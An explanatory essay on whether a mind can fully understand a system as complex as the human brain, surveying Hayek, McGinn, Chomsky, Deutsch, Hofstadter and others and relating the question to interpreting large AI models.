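# Can humans fully understand a system as complex as the human brain, and what follows for AI?

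## What it would mean to understand a brain completely

According to a well-known saying, if the human brain were simple enough for people to understand, people would be too simple to understand it. Philosophers, mathematicians and neuroscientists still disagree about whether a mind can fully understand a system as complex as itself. The question also matters in practice, because companies now train AI systems whose inner workings their own engineers can only partly explain, and those engineers have to decide how far to trust them.

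In *Modern Adage*, O'Toole (2016) reports that the earliest printed version he could find is in a 1977 book, *The Biological Origin of Human Values*, by the physicist George Edgin Pugh. The saying heads a chapter on the mysteries of the mind, and a footnote credits Pugh's father, Emerson M. Pugh, with using it around 1938. The 1938 date therefore rests on the son's recollection. By 1980 other writers were crediting the biologist Lyall Watson.

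George Pugh, who put the saying into print, also believed that he had found the brain's design. *Values and the Theory of Motivation* (Pugh, 1979) summarises the thesis of his book, that the brain shares one basic design with the computerised decision systems he and his colleagues built. Both attach values to outcomes and choose actions by those values. In the brain, the values take the form of sensations such as pain, hunger, joy and shame. The saying is compatible with Pugh's belief if "understand" means more than one thing.

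### Five senses of "understand"

A technician could have a complete wiring diagram of a pocket calculator, showing every transistor and connection, and still study it for a week without noticing that the device does arithmetic.

A colleague enters the diagram into circuit-simulation software. She now has an accurate simulation, a model that reproduces the calculator's behaviour step by step. She can run it to find out what the display will show after any sequence of keys, but this may not help her understand why. Modellers of larger systems face a related difficulty called Bonini's paradox. As a model becomes more complete, it becomes harder to understand, until it is as puzzling as the thing it copies.

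Prediction is different again, because it doesn't require knowing how a device works inside. A schoolchild who has never opened a calculator can predict that it will give 56 for 7 × 8. But the child's arithmetic sometimes gives the wrong prediction. On many cheap calculators, 1 ÷ 3 × 3 gives 0.9999999 instead of 1, because the device keeps only as many digits as it can display and drops the rest.

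An engineer could have warned the child, because engineers know a short explanation of how the calculator adds. The calculator stores each number using a fixed number of digits and adds column by column, carrying as children do on paper. That explanation covers every sum, and an engineer can give it without knowing the layout of any particular chip.

One form of verification is proving that a property holds. The other forms are checks that fall short of proof. Suppose the manufacturer wants to be certain that the calculator adds correctly. There are 10¹⁶ ordered pairs of eight-digit numbers, counting those with leading zeros, and testing them all at one per second would take more than 300 million years. But if the adding circuit consists of eight identical stages, each of which adds two digits and a carry, then 200 tests cover every input a single stage can receive (ten digits by ten digits,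 with or without a carry). A short argument extends the result to all eight stages. A computer can carry out a proof like this by itself, which guarantees to the manufacturer that the calculator adds correctly even though perhaps nobody can explain why it does. Some properties can be proved with hardly any understanding of the calculator. For example, the display will never show nine digits because it has only eight places.

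Someone who fully understood a system would have a correct description of it, and could predict what it will do in any case and explain why. An engineer can understand a calculator this way.

Scientists often manage some of these achievements without the others. Sanjuán (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Chaos, Prediction and Understanding in Science*, describes work by the physicist Edward Ott and collaborators on a chaotic system, in which tiny differences at the start grow until they dominate the outcome. The team trained a machine-learning program on past data from the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, which physicists use to study turbulence. Without access to the equation itself, the program forecast the system's evolution for eight Lyapunov times. A Lyapunov time is roughly how long two almost identical states take to diverge. By Sanjuán's account, this was eight times further than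 earlier methods had reached, and a hybrid of the learned program and a conventional model reached twelve Lyapunov times.

It is possible to explain how a system works without being able to predict what it will do. Newton's laws describe and explain how three bodies move under one another's gravity, but long-range predictions of their paths generally fail because nobody can measure the starting positions exactly. If brain activity is chaotic in the same way, even an outside observer with a perfect theory could not always predict what a brain will do. Full understanding would then fail for a reason unrelated to minds studying themselves.

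### Knuth's criterion and Marr's levels

In a 1974 article, the computer scientist Donald Knuth proposed a demanding test of understanding. He wrote that a person does not really understand something until he can teach it to a computer, "express it as an algorithm", meaning a procedure exact enough for a machine to carry out. Rapaport (2010), in *Understanding by Teaching (a Computer)*, quotes the article at length. Knuth's example was linguists, who thought they understood languages until they tried to explain them to computers. In his Turing Award lecture of the same year, *Computer Programming as an Art*, Knuth (1974) used the test to define science as whatever people understand well enough to teach to a computer. He called everything else they do an art, including speaking, listening and most of daily life.

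Rapaport uses the criterion to explain the early record of AI. People know how to teach chess and calculus to other people, so programmers could teach them to machines fairly easily. Nobody knows how to teach an infant its first language or teach anyone to see, so teaching machines to do these things took much longer.

Language models complicate Knuth's criterion because they now produce fluent prose with an algorithm that no person wrote. A training procedure adjusted billions of numbers until the output was good. This does not refute the criterion as Knuth worded it in the article. He made being able to write the algorithm necessary for understanding, but did not claim there that having the algorithm is sufficient. In *Definitively Identifying an Inherent Limitation to Actual Cognition*, Charlesworth (2019) builds on the criterion in his theorems about self-knowledge and adds the missing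 requirement that people comprehend the simulating program as well as write it.

In *Vision* (1982), the neuroscientist David Marr described what a complete account of an information-processing device must cover, rather than proposing a pass-or-fail test like Knuth's. He argued that such an account has to work at three levels. The computational level covers what the device computes and why that is the right thing to compute. The level of representation and algorithm covers how the device encodes its inputs and outputs, and the procedure it uses to get from one to the other. The level of implementation covers the physical parts that carry out the procedure.

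Each level explains different things about the calculator. It shows 56 for 7 × 8 because 56 is the product, and facts about its transistors would not improve that explanation. It shows 0.9999999 instead of 1 because of how it represents fractions. If its digits are faint, the battery is low. A person can be an expert at one level and ignorant at the next, like the technician with the wiring diagram. Developers of a language model are in a similar position. They can read every number in the model's file, but the middle level is missing. Interpretability research, which tries to explain a trained network's behaviour from its internal workings, is largely a search for that level.

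### Programs, Turing machines and the halting problem

Several of the arguments about self-understanding are theorems about computers, and readers need three ideas to follow them. The first is a program, which is a finite list of instructions that a machine can follow without using judgement.

In 1936 the English mathematician Alan Turing described a simplified version of machines of this kind. A Turing machine has a tape divided into squares, as long as the job requires, a head that reads and writes one symbol at a time, and a finite table of rules. For a given state and symbol, a rule specifies which symbol to write, whether to move one square left or right, and which state to enter next. Given enough memory, as Charlesworth notes, any program in C, Java or Python is equivalent to some Turing machine, so what mathematicians prove about Turing machines also holds for ordinary computers.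 If some program could accurately simulate a human mind, the theorems would bear on minds too.

The halting problem is the question of whether a given program with a given input will eventually stop or run forever. Turing's 1936 paper implies that no single program can answer this correctly for every program and input. Many individual cases are still easy. A program that adds two numbers and prints the sum will stop, and a program whose only instruction is to repeat itself will run forever.

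Other cases are very hard, even for tiny programs. One such program starts with a positive whole number, halves it if it is even, triples it and adds one if it is odd, and repeats until it reaches 1. Starting from 27, it takes 111 steps and climbs as high as 9,232. Computers have tried every starting number up to at least 10²⁰, and the program has always stopped. Its full description fits in one sentence, and anyone can simulate it perfectly with pencil and paper, but mathematicians have worked for more than eighty years without proving that it always stops.

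Turing gave a different warning in 1950, that failing to find the rules behind a system's behaviour is poor evidence that it has none. He had put a small program on the Manchester computer that answered any sixteen-digit number with another. He knew exactly how it worked, but he defied anyone else to learn enough from its replies to predict its answer to a new number.

### The size of the systems

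Brains and large AI models are many orders of magnitude larger than these examples. The standard figure for the human brain is 86 billion neurons, and *The uniqueness of the human brain* places 16 billion of them in the cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer. Both numbers are uncertain. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, compared the underlying studies and concluded that the total could be anywhere from 61 to 99 billion. For the cortex, three studies found averages of about 10, 16.5 and 21 billion, and individuals within each study differed by a factor of two or more.

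Synapses, the junctions through which neurons pass signals to one another, are even harder to count than neurons, so researchers estimate their number by multiplying the number of neurons by the average number of synapses per neuron. *Wilson–Cowan Equations for Neocortical Dynamics* gives each cortical neuron about seven thousand incoming terminals. With 16 billion neurons, the cortex alone would then have roughly 110 trillion synapses. But the same review assumes 50 billion cortical neurons, which would triple the total. *On human nanoscale synaptome* halves the product to avoid counting each synapse twice, which is right if the figure per neuron includes both incoming and outgoing connections. A hundred trillion is therefore reasonable only as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

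The number of possible states is a bigger obstacle than the number of parts. Even if we simplify drastically and treat each neuron as a switch that is either on or off, the Wilson–Cowan review's figure of 50 billion neurons gives about 10 to the power of 15 billion possible configurations. Writing that number out would take about 15 billion digits. Nobody could list every case to find out what a brain will do in each one. Knowing that would require some regularity that reduces the number of cases to check, as the calculator's identical stages allowed 200 tests to replace 10¹⁶.

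The corresponding figure for a language model is its count of weights, the numbers set in training that determine what the network does. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion of them in 2020. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2025, has about a trillion. Someone who read one weight a second without stopping would need about 32,000 years to finish Kimi K2. At the same rate, 110 trillion synapses would take about three and a half million years. The comparison is limited because a weight is a single number that anyone with the file can copy exactly, while a synapse is a living structure that changes in size and strength.

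The data needed for complete understanding would also be hard to get. In *The limits of neuroscience*, published in The Transmitter, the neuroscientist Mark Humphries considers recording a large fraction of a human brain's neurons while stimulating another large fraction with light. So many photons would scatter in the tissue that noise might obscure the signal. The light would also heat the neurons enough to change their firing, and getting lenses to the deeper structures would damage the tissue the researchers wanted to observe. Humphries lists three conditions for neuroscience to end in complete understanding: the knowledge must be finite, people must be able to obtain it, and they must be able to grasp it. He points out that even if each condition has a probability of 79 per cent, the chance of all three is below one half. The 79 per cent is an illustration, and the calculation assumes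 that the conditions are independent.

### Three views

There are roughly three views on the question. The economist Friedrich Hayek held that no mind can completely explain its own operation. Others, including the physicist David Deutsch, hold that humans can in principle understand everything about the mind, however long it takes. The third view is that reliable results can stand in for understanding. Humphries ends up close to this view. He would count it as a good ending if neuroscientists could predict brains well enough to repair them when they go wrong.

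## The view that a mind cannot explain itself

In *The Sensory Order* (1952), Hayek argued step by step that no mind can fully explain itself. Most of the book, which he first drafted in 1920, is a theory of how the nervous system produces sensations. The argument comes in the last chapter and starts from that theory.

### Hayek's argument from classification

According to Hayek, a nerve impulse has no quality of its own. An impulse amounts to a sensation of yellow because of its connections with other impulses and the effects they have together. Impulses with the same effects form a class, even if their physical causes differ. Many mixtures of light waves look equally yellow, and a person who sees yellow has in this sense already classified the light.

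Hayek thought that explanation was a more elaborate kind of classification. To explain an event, the brain builds a model of it out of elements whose behaviour it already knows. Hayek required an explanation to show both why the event happened and what would have happened under different conditions. For example, a cook whose milk has boiled over knows how milk behaves over high and low flames, with and without stirring. By combining these facts, she can say why it boiled over and what would have happened over a lower flame.

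He then claimed that an apparatus that classifies must always be more complex than the things it classifies. He found this plausible but wanted a stricter proof, so he needed a numerical measure of complexity. For an object, he counted the headings under which the apparatus classifies it. Suppose a machine sorts apples by whether they are ripe, whether they are bruised and whether they are large. With three headings, an apple's complexity is 3. For the apparatus, he counted the classes to which it has to respond differently. Three yes-or-no properties give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations, so the machine's complexity is 8. In general, n such properties give 2ⁿ combinations. With 30 properties, the machine would have to tell apart about a billion kinds of apple.

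An apparatus that builds models has to be more complex still, because it must represent how each element would behave in many situations besides the actual one. The brain is such an apparatus, and Hayek concluded that it can fully explain only things less complex than itself, which rules out both its own operations and other human brains. A more complex brain might be able to explain ours, but not itself.

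In his view, explaining one thought at a time would not avoid the problem. Each mental event gets its character from its relations to all the others, so fully explaining one would require explaining the whole mind. He also described an infinite regress, in which a complete account of how the mind pictures the world would have to include a picture of that picturing, then a picture of that, and so on. This regress doesn't depend on the claim that classifiers are more complex than what they classify.

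### What Hayek thought people could still know

Hayek thought people could still have what he called an explanation of the principle for the mind, which covers how a system works in general but not its particular states. Most people understand clocks this way. They know roughly how a mechanism can turn a pair of hands at constant speed, but they could not say where the hands of a particular clock will be at a given moment. Hayek offered his own theory of sensation as an explanation of this kind.

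A person explaining a clock can usually add detail until the explanation covers that particular clock. Sometimes adding enough detail is too hard in practice. Physicists know how waves form on water, but Hayek doubted that anyone would ever predict the shape of one wave at a given place on the ocean. He considered this a practical limit that scientists can keep pushing back, unlike the absolute limit on a brain explaining itself.

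Some recent doubts about understanding the brain concern practical limits of this kind. *Learning Principles for Overcoming Non-ideal Factors in Brain* (2026) points to the vast number of interacting parts and to processes that last from milliseconds to years, and concludes that a complete mathematical understanding may never be possible. In *An interview with Bernard Teissier* (2026), the mathematician compares the brain to a cloud whose outline we can roughly draw. He thinks even a rough understanding of what goes on inside would be fantastic progress, and that we are very far from it. Neither doubt depends on the brain studying itself, since a visitor from another planet with a mind like ours would face the same difficulty.

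Hayek saw no contradiction in people using their knowledge of the principle on which the brain works to build a machine that reproduces the brain's action and predicts what the brain will do. He compared this to building a calculator, whose designers know the rules it follows but not the answers it will give. His argument therefore allows for a successful simulation of a brain, but holds that no person could follow in full detail why the simulation does what it does.

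### Which measure of complexity would make the premise true?

A weakness in Hayek's proof is that he measures the object and the apparatus differently. For an apple he counts the properties of one apple, but for the machine he counts every kind of apple it might be given. A machine with only 30 lamps, one for each property of the apple, can show about a billion different patterns.

If complexity means the number of different responses a device can give, Hayek's premise is true almost by definition, but it is then unclear why this should stop a brain from explaining a brain. He adds that a scheme for classifying classification schemes must be more complex still, and the apple machine illustrates this. There are 2⁸ = 256 possible machines that accept or reject each of the eight kinds of apple, so a device with only eight responses could not give each machine its own response. However, someone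 can understand one of these machines by having a correct account of it, without having a separate response for all 256.

A defender of Hayek could reply that even one brain could face an enormous range of situations, and that a full explanation has to cover what it would do in each. This requirement is reasonable, but a short rule can sometimes meet it. The rule for carrying digits explains all 10¹⁶ sums that the eight-digit calculator can receive.

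Another way to measure a thing's complexity is by its description length, the size of the shortest program that produces it. Mathematicians call this Kolmogorov complexity. A string of a million bits (0s and 1s) that repeats 01 throughout has a tiny description length, because a program can produce it by printing "01" half a million times. A string of a million bits produced by tossing a coin almost certainly has no program much shorter than itself, because there are far fewer short programs than there are strings of that length. Fewer than one such string in a thousand has a program more than ten bits shorter than itself.

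By this measure, simple devices routinely classify things far more complex than themselves. A few lines of code can put a library of novels in alphabetical order. A program can meet Hayek's stricter condition, that the apparatus respond differently to any two objects that differ, just by copying whatever it receives. In Python this takes fewer than 50 characters, or about 400 bits. The table compares that program with a typical file of 8,000 random bits.

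| Measure | The file | The copying program |
|---|---|---|
| Hayek's count | 8,000 headings | 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ classes, a number with 2,409 digits |
| Description length | about 8,000 bits | at most about 400 bits |

Hayek's proof relies only on the number of different responses, and the copying program gives all of them, even though copying a file does not explain it.

One of Hayek's own illustrations has a similar problem. He describes a calculator whose highest number is 999,999,999 and points out that 500 million different pairs of numbers add up to that total alone. The number of additions the machine can perform is therefore too large for it to display, and he infers that no calculating machine could work out how many operations it can perform. If we count only additions of two different numbers, the total is exactly 500,000,000 squared, or 25 followed by sixteen zeros. That doesn't fit on the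 display, but anyone can get it by using the same calculator to multiply 5 by 5 and then counting the zeros on paper.

Description length supports a weaker version of the premise. By definition, a program that receives no input cannot produce anything with a description length greater than its own size. But it could still produce something as complex as itself, which Hayek's conclusion rules out. Scientists also receive plenty of input, since they can examine brains and write down what they find. Whether one brain could store such a record is a separate question from how complex a classifier has to be.

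Nobody knows the description length of a human brain, and estimates of its complexity depend heavily on what is counted. *Fundamental Complexity Measures of Life* (2012) puts the brain at 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷ bits, based on its neurons and synapses, and the human genome at about 10⁹ bits. The genome figure is at least a million times smaller, although the genome guides the growth of the whole body, including the brain. The paper treats this as a paradox and resolves it by attributing the larger figure to the neural network's memory. If that is right, much of an adult brain's complexity comes from experience. An explanation of the brain's general principles would describe the rules by which brains grow and learn, which might be far shorter.

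### What Hayek's defenders say

Hayek explicitly allowed for a machine that could predict what a brain will do, but some of his defenders claim more than he did. *Hayek's Terra Incognita of the Mind* presents him as holding that neither man nor machine can ever predict the human mind, and uses his theory to defend the market system. According to Man Without Qualities' *but our brain can't understand the picture* (2020), Hayek considered his limit on explanation a generalised case of Gödel's incompleteness theorem, although his chapter on the limits of explanation does not use that theorem.

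Hayek's view is commonly defended on political grounds. *Beyond Complexity* (2011) describes how scholars use *The Sensory Order* to support his case against "constructivist rationalism", roughly the belief that people can design a society's institutions by reason alone. If people can have only an explanation of the principle for minds and other complex phenomena, planners will never know enough to direct a society in detail. This case could hold even if Hayek's proof fails, because the possibility of predicting millions of people in principle does not help a planner who cannot do it in practice.

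### Gros's complexity conundrum

The physicist Claudius Gros (2011), in *Emotional control*, raised a similar possibility without offering a proof. If greater intelligence always requires a more complex brain or more complex software, each increase would let a mind understand more complex things but also make that mind harder to understand. Gros asks whether the complexity a mind can handle might always stay below that of the brain or software supporting it. He calls this the complexity conundrum.

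He admits that this is speculation and calls the question "handwaving and rather philosophical". The link between intelligence and complexity is only a working hypothesis, and he gives no scale for measuring how complex a brain is or how much complexity a mind can understand. Without such a scale, nobody can check whether a brain's complexity always exceeds what its mind can understand. He suggests that the problem might partly explain why neuroscientists have struggled to find the brain's overall working principles, but they might have struggled anyway because the experiments are so difficult.

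Gros is more hopeful elsewhere in the same paper. Humans have too few genes to specify the brain's algorithms one by one, so he thinks a few hundred general principles might be enough for a basic understanding, with the rest arising through self-organisation. In Hayek's terms, this would be an explanation of the principle.

Gros also says that the conundrum would not stop people from building human-level AI, since they could use trial and error or copy the brain by brute force. But he thinks it would rule out a "singularity", a runaway process in which intelligent machines keep improving themselves, because no machine, however intelligent, could understand its own design. These claims are hard to reconcile, because if people can use trial and error to build a mind they don't understand, machines could presumably improve themselves the same way.

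### Cognitive closure

Hayek and Gros both see complexity as the obstacle, but the philosopher Colin McGinn, in *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989), attributes it to limits on the kinds of concepts humans can form. He calls a mind "cognitively closed" to a property or theory if the mind's ways of forming concepts can never let it grasp that property or theory. Monkeys, for example, presumably cannot grasp the property of being an electron, even though electrons are real. McGinn sees no reason to assume that human minds can grasp everything real.

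McGinn asks how the brain produces consciousness. He is sure that some natural property of the brain explains it, but argues that humans can never grasp that property. Introspection won't reveal it, because people are aware of their experiences but not of how those experiences depend on the brain. Looking at the brain won't reveal it either, because the senses present things laid out in space, and he thinks no spatial property could make the link to consciousness intelligible.

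Scientists often form hypotheses about things they cannot see. They arrived at the idea of a molecule, for example, by imagining much smaller versions of ordinary objects. McGinn argues that this method cannot identify the property that explains consciousness, because people introduce new concepts only when the data require them, and data about the brain's physical activity require only physical concepts.

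McGinn also makes an argument about bats, which find their way by echolocation. Humans cannot form a concept of what echolocation is like for a bat. But a general theory of how brains produce experiences would have to cover bats, and anyone who understood it would grasp what the bat's experience is like. He concludes that humans cannot understand such a theory.

In *Too hard for our kind of mind*, a London Review of Books review of McGinn's work, the philosopher Jerry Fodor suggests that being too stupid for the problem and being "smart in the wrong way" may be the same thing. McGinn distinguishes the two, saying that our descendants could grow much larger frontal lobes and still fail if they formed their concepts through perception and introspection.

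McGinn's argument therefore gives little support to the saying about brains too simple to understand themselves. It also leaves open whether people can understand how the brain operates. He writes that "everything physical has a purely physical explanation", and he does not claim that these explanations are beyond human reach. Neuroscientists might one day predict everything a person will say and do, and explain each step in terms of neurons, without knowing why any of it comes with experience. By the definition used here, they would fully understand the brain's operation. Hayek denies that they could reach that understanding.

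### Chomsky's mysteries and Rees's hunch

McGinn took much of his framework from the linguist Noam Chomsky, who distinguishes problems, which human minds can solve, from mysteries, which they cannot. In *Science, Mind, and Limits of Understanding*, Chomsky (2014) calls the existence of mysteries a truism for anyone who accepts modern biology. The genes that let humans grow arms and legs also prevent them from growing wings, and he expects mental capacities to work the same way. Rats, for example, cannot learn to run a maze whose solution depends on prime numbers, because they lack the concept.

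Chomsky applies this to mental processes in general as well as to consciousness, so his claim could cover the brain's operation. He rejects Deutsch's view that human progress has no bounds, arguing that something can be infinite and still leave things out, as the infinite set of English sentences leaves out every Greek one.

The astronomer Martin Rees suspects that science will first meet its limit in trying to understand brains, but Deutsch disputes this. Like Gros's conundrum, Rees's idea is a guess about very complex systems, and it would apply even if consciousness posed no special difficulty.

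### Has anyone shown that a particular question is closed?

The main objection to cognitive closure is that its defenders argue from analogy and never show that a particular question is beyond us. We know that rats cannot grasp prime numbers because we understand both rats and prime numbers, but nobody can make the same comparison between human minds and the truths they supposedly miss. The analogy is also imperfect because rats don't wonder about prime numbers, whereas humans can at least ask how the brain works. McGinn answers that a mind might recognise a problem without being able to solve it, as children often do, though most of those children learn the answer when they grow up.

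This objection has more force against Chomsky than against McGinn. Even if every organism has cognitive limits, it doesn't follow that the workings of the human brain lie beyond ours. Chomsky concedes that nobody knows whether his central example, the creative use of language, is beyond those limits. McGinn admits that analogy establishes only a possibility and that a long record of failure is "scarcely conclusive", so he offers a specific argument about consciousness. But at a crucial point in it, he asks readers to imagine a perceptible property of the brain that would remove the mystery, and predicts that they will fail. They may fail because the answer is unreachable, or because nobody has discovered it yet.

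Past judgements of this kind have a mixed record. In the seventeenth century, the philosopher John Locke thought that a true science of matter was beyond human reach. McGinn says Locke now looks wrong. Chomsky thinks Locke had a point, because Newton's gravity acts across empty space, which Newton himself found absurd. On Chomsky's account, scientists settled for theories they could understand, even though the world those theories describe remained inconceivable. A theory of the brain that met that standard would let people predict and explain what brains do, even if some of what it described still seemed inconceivable.

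## The view that nothing about the mind is beyond human understanding

In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), Deutsch argues that people can understand anything that any mind could understand, including minds themselves. He is partly replying to Rees, who had suggested that some aspects of reality may be beyond our brains, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's.

### Deutsch's universal explainers

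Deutsch's argument starts from physics. A universal computer can carry out any computation that any other computer can, given the right program and enough time and memory. Deutsch claims that such a machine could simulate any physical process to any desired precision. In an essay that internet users discussed in *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet*, he says this was a guess until he proved it in the 1980s. The proof assumes quantum theory.

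A brain is a physical object, so some program would reproduce what it does. A person with pencil and paper can carry out any program one step at a time. A person could therefore go through every step that a cleverer mind goes through.

Deutsch then argues that if our brains lack speed or memory, computers can supply it, just as pencil and paper have for centuries. If they lack something that no machine could supply, he thinks Rees is claiming that part of the world has no explanation, which Deutsch compares to believing in the supernatural. He concludes that people are "universal explainers", able to explain whatever can be explained, and guesses that any true AI would be one too. Such an AI might think much faster than we do, but it could not have an idea that people were in principle unable to follow.

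McGinn would reject the comparison with the supernatural, since he thinks consciousness has a natural explanation that uses concepts humans cannot form. Deutsch could reply that a mind with those concepts would be running a program that a person could also run on paper. But this reply works only if running the program would give the person that mind's understanding. One of Deutsch's defenders has pointed out online that Deutsch doesn't equate computing with explaining, since he allows for several kinds of universality. If so, Deutsch needs a further reason to think people have universality in explaining.

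A critic in *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* objects that a truly universal machine needs infinite memory, which no human has. The critic adds that people can't wipe their brains and load new ones, so they may be stuck with the structures they were born with. The memory objection is weaker than it seems, because a brain is finite and a finite amount of paper would be enough to simulate it. But if someone updated each of the cortex's roughly 110 trillion synapses once for every millisecond of brain activity, at one update per second, simulating a single second of thought would take about three and a half billion years.

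### What tools add to a bare brain

Boudry, Vlerick and Edis (2020), in *The end of science?*, defend a more modest claim. They think it is a mistake to measure the limits of science by what an unaided brain can do. Human eyes cannot see ultraviolet light, but instruments convert it into something visible. Writing, mathematics and computers extend thought in a similar way. No scientist can hold the whole climate system in mind, so climate scientists build mathematical models and use computers to work out the consequences. Riegler (1998), in an earlier paper also called *The end of science*, described such computer work as "externalized deductions".

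In *Human intelligence*, Boudry (2019) imagines alien anthropologists who visit Earth 40,000 years ago. They find no writing or mathematics, and report that evolution has fitted human brains to think about medium-sized objects in weak gravity and that humans will never conceive of curved space-time. But people with essentially the same brains later developed general relativity. The story is a good reply to the argument that brains cannot understand what they did not evolve to understand. It is weaker evidence that human understanding has no limits, because it mentions only things people managed to learn, which would exclude any truths permanently out of reach.

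Tools can also give people a correct theory of something they cannot picture. A tesseract is the four-dimensional equivalent of a cube. Boudry and colleagues doubt that even mathematicians can visualise one, but mathematicians can still work out its properties. Sliding a square at right angles to itself produces a cube, and sliding a cube in a fourth direction produces a tesseract. The cube has 8 corners at the start of the slide and 8 at the end, so the tesseract has 16. It has 32 edges: 12 from the cube's starting position, 12 from its final position, and 8 that the moving corners trace out.

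Boudry and colleagues distinguish "representational access", which is having an accurate theory, from "imaginative access", which is grasping it intuitively. Vlerick and Boudry had already used a similar distinction against McGinn in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure* (2017). They object that he shows only that the link between brain and consciousness bewilders us, but concludes that science can never find the right theory of it. Quantum mechanics bewilders people too, but physicists have the theory and use it to make extremely accurate predictions. The criticism fits passages in McGinn's later work where he writes that "the head spins in theoretical disarray". It works less well against his 1989 paper, where he gives reasons why neither introspection nor the study of brains could lead anyone to the right concept. If those reasons are sound, they rule out finding the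 theory as well as grasping it.

A theory of the brain that nobody could grasp would disappoint someone who hopes to understand the mind. Boudry and colleagues think people can often improve their grasp of a theory, partly by building one analogy on another. Newton explained how a planet stays in orbit by imagining a cannonball fired from a mountaintop, and Ernest Rutherford later explained the atom by comparing it to planets orbiting the sun. Physicists who work with quantum mechanics for years can often sense that an answer is wrong before they calculate it. Boudry and colleagues expect any limit to make each advance harder than the last, but they don't expect a point at which progress has to stop.

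Boudry and colleagues also put the burden of proof on the pessimists, who would have to show that no combination of tools, including future ones, could bring people closer to an answer. This is a fair demand of McGinn, who says that humans will never solve the mind–body problem. But Deutsch also makes a claim about every possible case, and a record of useful tools doesn't prove it. Boudry and colleagues make a weaker claim than Deutsch. They accept that there may eventually be theories that nobody can comprehend, and say only that it is too early to declare any particular question beyond human understanding.

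### Understanding a brain in layers

In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter argues that people can understand minds without keeping track of every neuron. He thinks it is reasonable to want to understand how brains work in general, as people understand car engines in general. He also thinks Gödel's theorem, which concerns what formal systems of mathematics can prove, does not prevent this. Rutgers' *Lecture 6 Quotes* collects some of the relevant passages.

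Hofstadter describes the same system at several levels. Programs in the language LISP, for example, can rewrite their own instructions. Someone who looks only at such a program will say that it changes itself. One level down, an unchanging program called an interpreter treats the first program as data and runs it. Both descriptions are correct. In the same way, people change how they think while their neurons go on following the same rules. Hofstadter says that an explanation of a mind must include "levels, mappings, and meanings" for anyone to comprehend it. A mapping translates one level into another, such as patterns of firing neurons into ideas.

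Each step up discards information, which Hofstadter regards as an advantage. Shivar, in *I Am A Strange Loop by Douglas Hofstadter*, quotes a later passage in which Hofstadter credits "drastic simplification" with letting people discover abstract essences and identify what matters. For example, an engineer can predict the pressure of a litre of air from its temperature and the amount of gas, without following any of its about 2.5 × 10²² molecules, because their individual movements average out. Neurons may not average out in the same way, since the activity of a small group of them might change what a person does next.

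Hofstadter also claims less than Deutsch. He says that understanding the working principles of brains is quite different from understanding one brain "in every last detail", let alone one's own. He hopes for something close to Hayek's explanation of the principle, which falls short of full understanding.

### What the history of science suggests

Although Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are best known for arguing that a superintelligent AI built with present methods would kill everyone, they think people can understand intelligence in principle. In *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they point out that scientists have often been wrong to call something permanently mysterious. In 1903, the physicist Lord Kelvin wrote that biologists were again accepting a "vital principle" beyond physical and chemical forces.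 Biologists have since explained a great deal of life without one. Yudkowsky and Soares think pessimism about understanding intelligence sounds less humble when it is stated as a prediction that scientists a million years from now will still know little more about intelligence than people did in 2025.

The record they describe leaves out claims about limits that have survived. Mathematicians have proved that no one can trisect every angle with a compass and unmarked ruler, or write a program that solves the halting problem, whereas Kelvin had no such proof. The history therefore counts only against people who infer a permanent limit from present ignorance rather than from a valid proof.

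Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that intelligence is regular enough to have general principles. Bees have brains specialised for hives and cannot build dams, but humans did not need a new brain region for each invention. Much the same genes that built brains for chipping handaxes also built the brains that designed nuclear reactors. Some people with amnesia tell the same joke several times, word for word, which Yudkowsky and Soares take as a sign that the brain is repeating a stable calculation that someone could in principle trace.

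Repetition shows that a process is reliable, but the rule behind it may still be long or hard to find. Turing's program on the Manchester computer was perfectly reliable but very hard to work out from its answers. They offer better evidence when they remark that your mother can predict your behaviour better than the best formal models of brains can. She does this without simulating your neurons, so some useful model of you must be small enough to fit in her head. But she could not write it down, and it covers only some of what you do.

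Yudkowsky and Soares think a layer of explanation is missing between neurons and everyday talk about anger or ambition. They compare it to knowing how the gears work in a car's differential, which lets the wheels turn at different speeds. Someone with this knowledge can make precise predictions as long as the gears mesh, and can see that those predictions will fail once the teeth wear down. Yudkowsky and Soares also point to progress of this sort in AI. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, and people understand all the principles it used because programmers wrote its code by hand.

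They are less confident about language models. The machinery behind one behaviour might occur in a thousand places in the network, so they accept that a model may have no description that is both complete and short. They compare this to a log fire. Chemists understand what fire is and why it happens, but may never be able to predict which fragment of wood will become the first ember to float away. On this view, scientists could have a good theory of intelligence and still not fully understand any particular brain or AI model.

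### Does carrying out a computation amount to understanding it?

In another online discussion, one participant imagined an immortal person simulating an advanced AI by hand, with a planet's worth of paper and pencils. The participant accepted that the whole system of person and paper could understand whatever the AI understands, but denied that the person would. GPT-3, for example, has 175 billion weights and performs roughly one multiplication per weight for each word or piece of a word it produces. At one multiplication a second, the immortal would need about 5,500 years to produce the first piece of a word. She would know which two numbers to multiply at each step, but not why the calculation led to that output.

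The same objection applies on a smaller scale. A commenter in *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* says that in kindergarten he could have learned to manipulate the symbols of Boolean logic, the algebra of true and false that computer circuits rely on, without knowing why he was doing it. He says that if he had forgotten a rule, he could not have worked it out again.

Rees accepts that Deutsch may be right about computability, but denies that computing something is the same as having insight into it. His example is the Mandelbrot set, an endlessly detailed pattern that comes from a very short rule. The rule starts from 0 and repeatedly squares the current number and adds a fixed number c. If c is 1, the results grow without limit (1, 2, 5, 26 and so on), so 1 is outside the set. If c is −1, they alternate between −1 and 0 forever, so −1 is in the set. Applying the rule to every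 point on a plane, with the points representing complex (two-dimensional) numbers, produces the pattern. Rees says that nobody who had only the rule could visualise the pattern as they can visualise a square.

Visualising something is a strict test of understanding, and people who fail it may still understand a good deal. Early computer pictures of the Mandelbrot set seemed to show separate islands, but mathematicians later proved that the set is connected. They could not have learned this just by applying the set's defining rule to one point after another.

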